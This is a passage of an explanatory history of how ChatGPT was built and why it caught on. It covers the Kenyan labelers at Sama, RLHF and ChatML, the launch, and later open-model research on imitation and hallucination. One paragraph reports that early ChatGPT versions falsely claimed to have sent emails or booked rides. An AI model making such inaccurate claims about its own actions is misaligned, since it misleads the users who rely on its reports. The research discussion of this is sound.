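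All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of bestiality in front of a child, and described reading such passages all week as "torture". Three said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages, some more than 1,000 words long, in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. The workers also said counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful because managers wanted them to keep working. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

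OpenAI confirmed the work had contributed to a tool it built into ChatGPT. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content.

Sama canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories for another project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees told Perrigo that managers had given them another reason, an article in TIME that month about Sama's work for Facebook. Most workers moved to lower-paid projects and lost the monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers explained that the company wanted to protect them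 from such material, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked on AI for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that Kenyan workers have since organized as the Data Labelers Association.

### "Without labelers, you have no ChatGPT"

Savreux told NBC News that a company could have all the researchers and neural networks it wanted, but "without labelers, you have no ChatGPT. You have nothing." In the AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni calls targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of current models and credits it with the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

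The second half of Savreux's claim is overstated. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 before it trained the model on any contractor's answers, and skilled users could already turn it into a simple chatbot. Luccioni's comparison also reflects more than human feedback, because GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could do far more, even as a base model.

OpenAI's method needed people to write and compare answers, and annotators preferred the resulting models to prompted GPT-3 by a wide margin. The alternatives at the time, such as FLAN, T0 and Anthropic's long prompt, also depended on text that people had written or labeled. OpenAI might have built an assistant in one of these ways, but tests with customers' prompts suggest it would have been less useful.

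Without the labels from workers at Sama, the language model might have written much the same answers, but OpenAI would have had a weaker filter to catch the worst of them. Perrigo considers the filter essential to making the chatbot suitable for everyday use. His argument is about whether OpenAI could responsibly release ChatGPT, rather than how the chatbot learned to answer.

OpenAI needed annotators, but not necessarily these particular ones. A separate group, hired without a screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original team did. This suggests that OpenAI could have replaced many of its annotators without greatly changing what the model learned, though it doesn't prove that the second group would have written equally good demonstrations, because they only judged finished models. Each worker was bargaining over one job that someone else could fill, which helps explain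 why the work paid so little even though OpenAI couldn't do without it.

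## 2022: how ChatGPT was made and why it caught on

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same three steps as InstructGPT, but had its annotators write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, instead of answering one prompt at a time. In the post that launched the chatbot on November 30, 2022, OpenAI (2022) called these "slight differences in the data collection setup". It described them in two paragraphs and did not say how many conversations the annotators wrote.

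### From single answers to conversations

Annotators could use a model's suggestions as they wrote their replies. OpenAI mixed the new conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues, presumably by treating each old prompt as a user's message and each demonstration as the assistant's reply.

The comparisons also changed, and now began with annotators chatting with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked annotators to rank them. OpenAI then trained reward models on the rankings, used them for PPO, and repeated the process several times. In the reward r(x, y), the prompt x was now the whole conversation so far, so a reply could score badly for ignoring something the user had mentioned three messages earlier.

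Each score still covered only one message. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that the models learned "to produce a single message that gets high approval" from a reader. This may help explain why the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, a weakness OpenAI admitted at launch. A guess gives an annotator an answer to like straight away, whereas a question leads to one only in the next message. OpenAI did want the model to ask. Leike lists follow-up questions among the goals of the training in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review interview with four of ChatGPT's makers. In one sample in the launch post, ChatGPT asks a programmer for more of the code before suggesting a fix.

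### Turning a chat into text

ChatGPT still works by predicting the next token, so software has to turn each conversation into a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI first documented its format for this in March 2023, when it began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, developers sent a list of messages, which software converted into tokens using a format called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML.

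In ChatML, every message starts with an opening marker and a label for the speaker, and ends with a closing marker. The markers are tokens reserved for this purpose. The labels are "system", "user" and "assistant", and the system message holds instructions from whoever runs the service. In an example from OpenAI's ChatML documentation, the system message tells the model that it is ChatGPT, "a large language model trained by OpenAI", and to answer concisely, and gives the date.

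Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and the right reply is "Lima." Leaving out the system message, the conversation consists of these pieces:

| Piece of text | Where it comes from when someone uses the model | Does it usually count in the fine-tuning loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker and the label "user" | Software | No |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | User | No |
| Closing marker | Software | No |
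| Opening marker and the label "assistant" | Software | No |
| "Lima." | Model | Yes |
| Closing marker | Model | Yes |

During supervised fine-tuning, the annotator writes "Lima." and software adds the closing marker. The model then trains on predicting both from everything before them. OpenAI has not said exactly which tokens it trained ChatGPT to predict, but leaving out the user's words is common practice. *Chat Template Description*, from the manual for the fine-tuning tool XTuner, describes a stricter version that trains the model to predict only the assistant's last message.

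A model learns where its turn ends from the last row of the table. A base model has never seen the closing marker, so after "Lima." it predicts more text, such as a sentence about the city or another quiz question. If it gives the marker a probability of 1 percent, the loss for that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Training on many conversations might raise the probability to 90 percent and cut the loss to about 0.1. The model has then learned to give a short factual question a short reply and end its turn.

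When the model produces the closing marker, the software stops it and waits for the user. If the user asks "How many people live there?", the software adds this message with its own markers and sends the whole conversation through the model again. Because this includes the earlier text, the model can work out that "there" means Lima.

Grinberg's 2020 chatbot had to rely on plain labels and a stop sequence. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT on the special tokens. Microsoft still advised developers to set the closing marker as a stop sequence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) later described the same division of labor, in which the application always sets the speaker's role and the model generates the content and the signal that its turn is over.

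The closing marker also affects how long answers are. If the model gave the marker the same probability q after every sentence, the average answer would have 1/q sentences, which is two if q is 0.5 and five if q is 0.2. In a real model, q depends on what the model has just written, but rankings that favor long answers tend to lower q. OpenAI wrote at launch that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose", partly because annotators "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

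The markers also address GPT-3's tendency to follow a question with more questions. When the model begins to write, the user's message has ended and the assistant's has started, and in the training conversations an assistant's message almost never contains the rest of a worksheet. OpenAI's documentation for ChatML also says that developers could not have the model complete an unfinished message, such as "This morning I decided to eat a giant".

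### A clearer job for annotators

That unfinished sentence also illustrates why Schulman thinks chat worked better. Someone writing a demonstration for it has to decide whether to finish the sentence, continue the story for a page, or ask what is going on. Schulman told Patel that the task for earlier instruction-following models, which he summed up as "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", confused both the models and the people labeling the data. With chat, "people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like". He believes this gave the model a more coherent personality and made it behave sensibly in more situations.

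The argument is plausible, since much of an InstructGPT annotator's work was figuring out what a prompt's writer wanted. It would be easy to check by comparing how often annotators agreed with one another. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73 percent of the time, and ChatGPT's should have agreed more often if the job became clearer, but OpenAI's launch post doesn't give their rate. Chat still leaves some ambiguity, because a user can paste in a poem without saying what to do with it. Schulman says the team combined the conversations with the instruction data to get "the best of both worlds".

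Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". He gave no measurements.

Schulman noticed that chat models had a better sense of their own limits. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, so the team wrote some examples in which the assistant explains that it can't do such things. Schulman recalled to Patel that about 30 examples (he was not sure of the exact number) were enough, even mixed in with all the other data, and that the model also stopped claiming abilities the examples had not mentioned. If he is roughly right, the model needed very few examples to learn its limits once it had a consistent character.

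### "As a language model trained by OpenAI"

Early users of ChatGPT soon became familiar with the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Leike told Heaven that nobody had deliberately put it into the model, and that it "emerged" during training because annotators ranked answers containing it highly.

The annotators had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought they also began to favor what they considered good practice, "like not pretending to be something that you're not". Once annotators preferred answers that included the phrase, the reward model automatically gave such answers higher scores, and PPO made the phrase more likely, even in conversations where nobody had asked what the model was.

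This doesn't explain where the first few instances came from. They may have come from a system message like the one in the ChatML documentation, which contains nearly the same words, but OpenAI has not said whether it used that message during the original training. At launch, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's habit of restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI as an example of a phrase it overused. OpenAI blamed biases in the training data and over-optimization, the problem its researchers had met in 2020 when they pushed a summarization model too hard toward high scores. An annotator who compares two answers may reasonably prefer the one that is open about being a machine, but users had less reason to like the disclaimer because they saw it many times a day.

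### Could outsiders have made it?

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. "Not exactly", Schulman replied. He could not remember whether GPT-3.5 was available for fine-tuning at the time, but said that if it was, an outsider could have made something "decently close".

He added that a single round of fine-tuning on purely human-written data would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting such data perfectly, even when the quality is very high. An outsider without reinforcement learning would have needed several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them, and the model trained on the edited versions. Edited drafts stay closer to what the model can already produce. OpenAI's annotators could see model-written suggestions as they worked, so their answers were probably somewhere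 between purely human-written text and edited model drafts.

Schulman thought that having people repeatedly correct the model's own output could achieve most of what PPO did, which is a notable concession from PPO's coinventor. He was assuming that the outsider started with GPT-3.5. He gave this opinion from memory in 2024, about an experiment that nobody had run in 2022.

### A launch with low expectations

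Schulman's team worked on the chat assistant for most of 2022. It could browse the web at first, as WebGPT had, but the team came to rely on what the model already knew. In August, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model. Its first fine-tuned versions followed instructions instead of holding conversations, and "people forgot about chat for a little while", Schulman told Patel.

OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. Sam Altman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he worried that introducing the chat interface and GPT-4 together would feel to the public like a machine passing for human, so he proposed releasing the interface first with the weaker GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues did not expect it to be very good, since they were used to GPT-4 by then. The chatbot was nearly called "Chat with GPT-3.5", but Altman objected right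 before the launch.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saw the launch mainly as a way to test the servers before GPT-4 came out. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls that about 200 people had tried the chatbot beforehand and OpenAI "had to pay them to use it". Schulman described a smaller group to Manke, 30 or 40 friends and relatives who "basically liked it", though "no one really raved about it". Fedus remembered the private test more fondly and told Heaven it had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product. The three men may have been describing different groups of testers.

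Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told BG2Pod that it was free because OpenAI meant it as a demo and planned to close it after a month. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Heaven (2023) reports in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* that, by some estimates, it reached 100 million in January 2023.

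### The case for crediting post-training

Three months after the launch, OpenAI staff told Heaven that the technology inside ChatGPT was mostly not new. Schulman said that its raw abilities, "as assessed by standard benchmarks", did not differ much from those of earlier OpenAI models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Leike said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" and that "the same basic models" had been available through the API for almost a year. In his view, the change was that OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

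The argument is that if two products have about equal abilities and only one becomes a sensation, abilities can't be the reason. Most of the known technical differences are in post-training, so it is the natural candidate for the explanation. Heaven's article calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce".

Leike and Schulman had worked on this kind of training for years, so they had reason to think well of it, but they also knew the models better than anyone outside OpenAI. A more serious limit on their argument is that the earlier API models they compared ChatGPT with included text-davinci-002, which had also been through post-training. Measuring ChatGPT against that model can support crediting the conversations, the comparisons made on them, or PPO, but it can't show how much post-training as a whole helped. The customer tests of InstructGPT against GPT-3 are much better evidence of that.

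Both men also gave reasons unrelated to training. Leike mentioned that ChatGPT was "easily accessible in a chat interface", and Schulman said that users could "get to what they want by going back and forth". Training made the model good at conversation, but users also needed an interface for talking to it.

### A better base model

ChatGPT's base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, rather than from the GPT-3 of 2020. Schulman told Patel that the base model was "quite good at language and code" and that the team soon realized it could help programmers. Altman says OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before the API existed, but "we just didn't think the model was good enough". He says copywriting was the only use of GPT-3 that had supported real businesses.

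In a post, OpenAI illustrated ChatGPT's progress by asking it and InstructGPT about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT answered that he died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had come. This difference is not clear evidence of better human feedback, because the post does not specify which version of InstructGPT gave the answer, and if that version was built on GPT-3, the base models differed too. It is also a single example that OpenAI chose.

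The main argument against this explanation is that GPT-3.5 had been on sale for months without attracting anything like ChatGPT's audience. A better base model was therefore not enough, though it may still have been necessary. Nobody knows how the public would have reacted to a chatbot made from the 2020 version of GPT-3, trained on the same conversations and offered on the same free web page.

### text-davinci-003, two days earlier

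On November 28, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 through its API. Like ChatGPT, it was a GPT-3.5 model trained with PPO, and it was similar in many other respects but lacked the chat format.

Scale compared text-davinci-003 with its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which was trained without PPO. The models had to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt contained four solved examples, text-davinci-003 got 87.2 percent right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6 percent, a difference of 11 reviews. But with no examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than its predecessor's, and about equal to text-davinci-002's with four examples. Text-davinci-003 could also write poems that rhymed.

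According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike wrote that text-davinci-003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. Scale's results fit that description well, since the newer model seems to have done without examples what the older one could do only after seeing them.

Text-davinci-003 was also wordier than text-davinci-002. When Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. ChatGPT, which was also trained with PPO, tended to run long too, and OpenAI traced ChatGPT's wordiness to annotators' preferences.

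After the release, people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were amazed by a rhyming poem the model wrote about the theory of relativity and then rewrote in the style of John Keats, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-3, stunning with rhyming poetry and lyrics* (2022). But TechRadar's *GPT-3 is making even more art obsolete* says that OpenAI "quietly released" the model, and the excitement stayed mostly among people who already followed such models.

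OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback, in the same week as ChatGPT, but it didn't become a mass phenomenon. Either something that ChatGPT had and text-davinci-003 lacked made the difference, or chance did. ChatGPT was trained on conversations, was better at recognizing its own limits, had a page designed for chatting, was free, and was launched for the general public. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

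Comparing text-davinci-003 with ChatGPT also cannot show that PPO or the better base model was unimportant, because both products had them. ChatGPT came out only two days after text-davinci-003, which might have found a larger audience if the gap had been six months.

Schulman told Patel that an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, evidently text-davinci-003, had come out a little before ChatGPT and would have been "decently close" to it with "a chat wrapper". He said the earlier model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and knowing its limits. On this account, training on conversations made a real but fairly modest difference to the model, and the remaining difference was in how people accessed it.

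### A free page where anyone could chat

Altman told Stratechery that before ChatGPT, developers in the Playground kept trying to chat with the models about whatever interested them, although nobody had designed the page for that. OpenAI took this as a sign of demand. Altman also thought a chat product would suit young people because texting is "the thing that young people mostly do".

Ordinary users of ChatGPT did not need to know what a prompt or a token was. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an illustrated overview of the models, suggests ChatGPT may have become popular because it was free, had a nice interface, seemed safer, and had OpenAI's name behind it. The overview calls text-davinci-003 in the Playground "very powerful" too.

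Price could explain part of the difference, though perhaps less than it seems to, since TechRadar describes the Playground as free. In March 2023, OpenAI began selling ChatGPT's model to developers for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of what it charged for its existing GPT-3.5 models. At that price, if 100 million people each had one 2,000-token conversation, the total would be $400,000 instead of $4 million. These are OpenAI's prices, not its costs, but a model that is cheap to run makes it much easier to keep a popular page free.

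Developers soon moved to chat as well. By July 2023, the chat version of the API accounted for 97 percent of the use of OpenAI's GPT models, according to the company's *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI also announced that it would retire text-davinci-003 in January 2024. It argued that a structured conversation often gives better results than free text. But developers who switched also got the lower price or access to GPT-4, so the 97 percent doesn't show how many preferred the format itself.

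A free chat page was not enough to make a chatbot popular either. Fedus told Heaven he thought the odds were against ChatGPT because there had been "so many prior attempts at a general-purpose chatbot". Someone who got a few evasive or nonsensical replies from an earlier chatbot would have had little reason to tell a friend about it.

### Timing and word of mouth

OpenAI chose the date because Altman expected to launch GPT-4 in January and wanted the chat interface out before the holidays. No staff member claims in these accounts that late November was an especially good moment, and the low guesses in the betting pool suggest that few employees expected it to be one.

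Timing could also have mattered because the technology had just become good enough for the public, a view Schulman leaned toward when he spoke to Manke. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than other models of similar quality, and because it was "maybe slightly above threshold" in how seldom it made things up. He also described a feedback effect, in which people showed one another how to use it and got ideas from what others had done. In the days after the launch, his Twitter feed filled with screenshots of ChatGPT.

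If ChatGPT spread by word of mouth and had to pass a threshold to catch on, it would be hard to tell which change deserved the credit. Suppose each new user persuades 0.9 other people, on average, to try the product. One initial user then leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 users, and the growth dies out. If the figure is 1.1 instead, each wave of users is larger than the last, and the growth continues until the product runs out of new people to reach. Better training could raise the figure from 0.9 to 1.1, and so could a simpler page or dropping the price. Whichever change came last would look decisive, although the product needed the others just as much. Under these conditions, ChatGPT could be far more popular than text-davinci-003 while being only slightly better.

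It would also explain why the testers gave so little warning of the chatbot's popularity. A few dozen people who each liked it, but had nobody outside the test to share it with, could not have shown how fast it would spread.

Schulman has since gone further, saying in an interview quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman* that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, no fixed technical limit prevented ChatGPT from being made before 2022. But those people would have needed to know which data to collect and which training steps work, and OpenAI spent the intervening years finding that out.

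Leike told Heaven that he would love to know what was behind ChatGPT's popularity: "Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know." OpenAI could have learned more by offering text-davinci-003 to some visitors and the chat model to others on the same free page, then counting how many in each group came back and how many brought friends. None of the staff accounts mentions such a test. Schulman's "decently close" is an expert's guess about how good the two models would have seemed, not about how many people would have used them.

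## 2023–2024: what written answers can and cannot teach

OpenAI did not publish the conversations used to train ChatGPT, so anyone who wanted to copy its training method had to get answers from somewhere else. They also needed a base model, and these became easier to get in February 2023, when Meta released the LLaMA family to academic researchers. Within months, groups with small budgets had fine-tuned LLaMA and other open models on answers from very different sources. Most of these groups skipped reinforcement learning, so their results come closer than OpenAI's products to showing what written answers can do alone.

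### Answers from models, employees and volunteers

The cheapest way to get written answers was to have a model write them. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 produce almost all of its own training data. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one solved example. Software then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list. The same tendency to continue text had made it a poor assistant. The team then used other few-shot prompts to have GPT-3 answer its own instructions. After filtering out near-duplicates, they had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

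One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found only 58 percent of the answers correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on unfamiliar academic tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which had also learned by supervised fine-tuning, scored 40.8. On 252 practical requests, such as drafting emails, the researchers found the fine-tuned GPT-3's answers acceptable about 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001's.

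GPT-3 improved after training on text it wrote itself, although four in ten of the answers were wrong. It can't have learned new facts from its own text, so it was presumably learning what an answer looks like and where to stop. Before this training, it usually wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and kept going. Better answers did help, and the model trained on outputs rewritten by text-davinci-003 did 10 percent better. More data helped less, and the gains nearly leveled off after 16,000 instructions.

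*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, used the same 175 starting tasks but had text-davinci-003 write both the new instructions and the answers. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 demonstrations and spent less than $100 on computing to fine-tune a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The five students on the team then compared the model's answers with text-davinci-003's in a blind test, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

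The result surprised the Stanford team, who cautioned that the test was small. In further use, Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. The $500 price is also a little misleading, because it leaves out the human work behind the answers Alpaca copied. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 on contractors' answers and rankings. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' answers to build competing models, and the team restricted Alpaca to academic research.

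Databricks, a software company, wanted a model that businesses could use. Its first attempt, Dolly, cost less than $30 to train, according to Data Storage ASEAN's *Databricks Launches Dolly 2.0, the World’s First Truly Open Instruction-Tuned LLM*. Databricks reported with some surprise in *Hello Dolly* (2023) that even open models several years old could learn to follow instructions. For the next version, it asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose. "We’re trying to show the model how to behave", its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The employees produced more than 15,000 examples, and Databricks released them for anyone to use, as VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0* reports. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, found this version much more interesting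 than the first, partly because none of its training set came from GPT-3.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection made by more than 13,500 volunteers. On a website, they wrote messages as the user or as the assistant, rated other people's messages, and ranked alternative replies. They earned points for each task, and a reply earned more if other volunteers ranked it highly. Moderators kept a "Trollboard" of the people who drew the most complaints. Volunteers wrote so many opening questions that a lottery decided which ones would continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 contained only the opening question, and only 10,968 were complete. A small number of very active people wrote a large share of the messages, so the collection is less diverse than the number of volunteers suggests.

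| Project | Who wrote the answers | Amount | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 examples | 175 handwritten tasks and the use of GPT-3 | About 5 points behind text-davinci-001 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 |
| Dolly 2.0 | Databricks employees | Over 15,000 examples | Staff time | Follows instructions, open to commercial use |
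| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | About 70,000 assistant messages | Unpaid work on over 625,000 tasks | Better than its base models on standard tests |

These results come from different tests on different base models, so we can't use them to rank the sources. They do show that it had become easy to get a base model to respond to a request instead of extending it, and that almost any large set of answers would work. It was harder to find out whether the responses were good.

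### Raters who mistook style for accuracy

By the spring of 2023, the makers of several such models reported that they had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitations. They fine-tuned base models with up to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online and tens of thousands of other ChatGPT answers. Crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

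The researchers were also impressed until they ran tests with known answers. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to requests of all kinds | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

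The broad imitations also did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge and programming. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

The crowd workers had missed this because the imitations sounded right. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13 percent of the time, the imitation with the most training 81 percent, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself 83 percent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for the base model to 98 percent for the imitation. In one example, a user asks how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older method. ChatGPT and the imitation both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation's is completely wrong. Someone who doesn't know the field couldn't quickly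 tell which to trust. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT, so the workers' haste and low pay can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also left out programming and non-English prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. That was sensible, but it probably made the imitation models look better, since running a faulty program exposes its errors however confident the answer sounds.

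The drop from 20 to 15 may overstate the damage. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected few words, so a model trained to chat can give the right name in a longer reply and be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between conversational training and such tests. The improvement to 27 is more informative. ChatGPT had generated those 6,000 examples from a handful of samples, so they probably contained few of the test's answers. Much of the gain must then have come from practice in producing short factual answers from information already in LLaMA.

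The imitations are useful for assigning credit because they combined a weaker base model with something like ChatGPT's manner, but did not match its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers should work on better base models. They add that they tried only supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning might have improved the imitations further.

### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

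Meta had the money to follow OpenAI's full method, and it published far more about what it did. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version of its next model. Meta first used public instruction data, then set aside millions of these examples in favor of several thousand better ones written by contractors, and the results improved notably. Earlier results from LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 selected examples, had also suggested that quality mattered more than quantity. Meta stopped buying demonstrations at 27,540.

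Before Meta's team stopped collecting handwritten answers, it compared 180 of them with answers from the model it had fine-tuned and found that the model's were often just as good. Another handwritten answer of the same quality would teach the model little, so the team moved the effort to comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one, and marked how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, about 51 for every handwritten answer.

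Many on the team had expected the opposite, because a demonstration supplies every word of a good answer while a comparison supplies little more than a choice between two. The researchers also regarded reinforcement learning as unstable. They give several reasons for changing their minds. Annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them all also learns from their worst work. The annotators seemed more consistent when they chose between answers. Comparisons were also cheaper and faster to collect, and the model's worst answers gradually disappeared as training went on.

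Touvron and colleagues' larger argument is that people can judge writing they could not have produced, just as many people who cannot paint can criticize art. Suppose an annotator and the model each write an excellent poem one time in ten. A single demonstration by the annotator has a 10 percent chance of being excellent. But if the model writes ten poems, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and the annotator only has to recognize it. Training on that poem can then improve the model before the next round. Meta did roughly this for most of the project, using a reward model instead of the annotator to pick the best of many answers, and added PPO only near the end.

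Touvron and colleagues go further and write that a model that learns from demonstrations can be no better than the best annotators. That is probably too strict, since a model might still outperform the people it imitates by making fewer mistakes, as the WebGPT team had noted. Meta, like OpenAI, did not test what would have happened if it had spent as much money on demonstrations as on comparisons. The comparisons were also not all informative. On helpfulness data, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices 81 percent of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, close to chance, when they could barely tell the answers apart.

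The argument also depends on the judge noticing what matters. Most people can tell whether a poem rhymes, but the crowd workers who read the imitation model's account of reinforcement learning could neither have written a correct one nor recognized a false one. A reward model trained on their choices would have learned to give higher scores to confidently worded lists.

### How a true answer can teach a model to make things up

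When a language model makes a plausible but false statement, researchers call it a hallucination. In a 2023 talk on the progress and challenges of RLHF, John Schulman argued that demonstrations can cause hallucinations even when they are all true. Leo Gao had made a related point in 2021, and Gudibande and colleagues repeat the argument as a reason not to train a model to imitate a better one.

Researchers at Google asked one of their base models "Where is Benedict located?", and its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The reference answer is Hubbard County. If an annotator who knows the place writes "Hubbard County" as a demonstration, and the model gives this answer a probability of 0.1 percent, the loss is −log 0.001, or about 6.9, and training will push it down. The model can lower the loss by storing the fact about Benedict, or by becoming more likely to name a specific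 county whenever a question concerns an unfamiliar town. The second change lowers the loss on many such examples, and it will also affect how the model answers questions about towns that did not appear in its training data.

The same model reliably answers "Ernest Holmes" when asked "Who founded Science of Mind?" A demonstration that gives his name trains it to state facts it has already learned, which is what the annotator intended in both cases. The annotator can't tell the two cases apart, because nothing on the page shows what the model has learned. Writing "I don't know" to be safe doesn't solve the problem, since it would train the model to give that reply even to questions it can answer correctly.

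Reinforcement learning could avoid this in principle, because the model produces the answers from its own knowledge and the reward can depend on whether they are right. Whoever gives the reward must be able to check the facts, and the model would need some internal sign of how likely it is to be right. Schulman told Patel that pretraining leaves a model "very calibrated", meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. In a podcast interview whose transcript is on Hugging Face, he said that a language model has, at least to some extent, "some internal representation of truthfulness".

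In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, using a large collection of short factual questions. They asked the model each question with ten different few-shot prompts and took 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36 percent of the collection fell into this category. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

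| Facts in the fine-tuning examples | Correct answers when training stopped early | Correct answers after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| All facts the model usually or sometimes missed but did partly know | 43.6% | 43.2% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It performed best after, usually, 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done almost no harm by then, but they did harm later, as the model memorized them. When the training data contained only unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. Long training alone doesn't explain this drop, since 50 passes over partly known facts barely lowered its accuracy.

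The harm also spread across subjects. Learning unknown facts about where places are located made the model worse at questions such as who founded a company. This fits Schulman's account, in which the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. So does Kang and colleagues' (2024) finding that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions much as it was trained to respond to unfamiliar examples. There may also be a second mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work from the same year in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model with this problem might say "Hubbard County" in the wrong context without having become more likely to guess in general.

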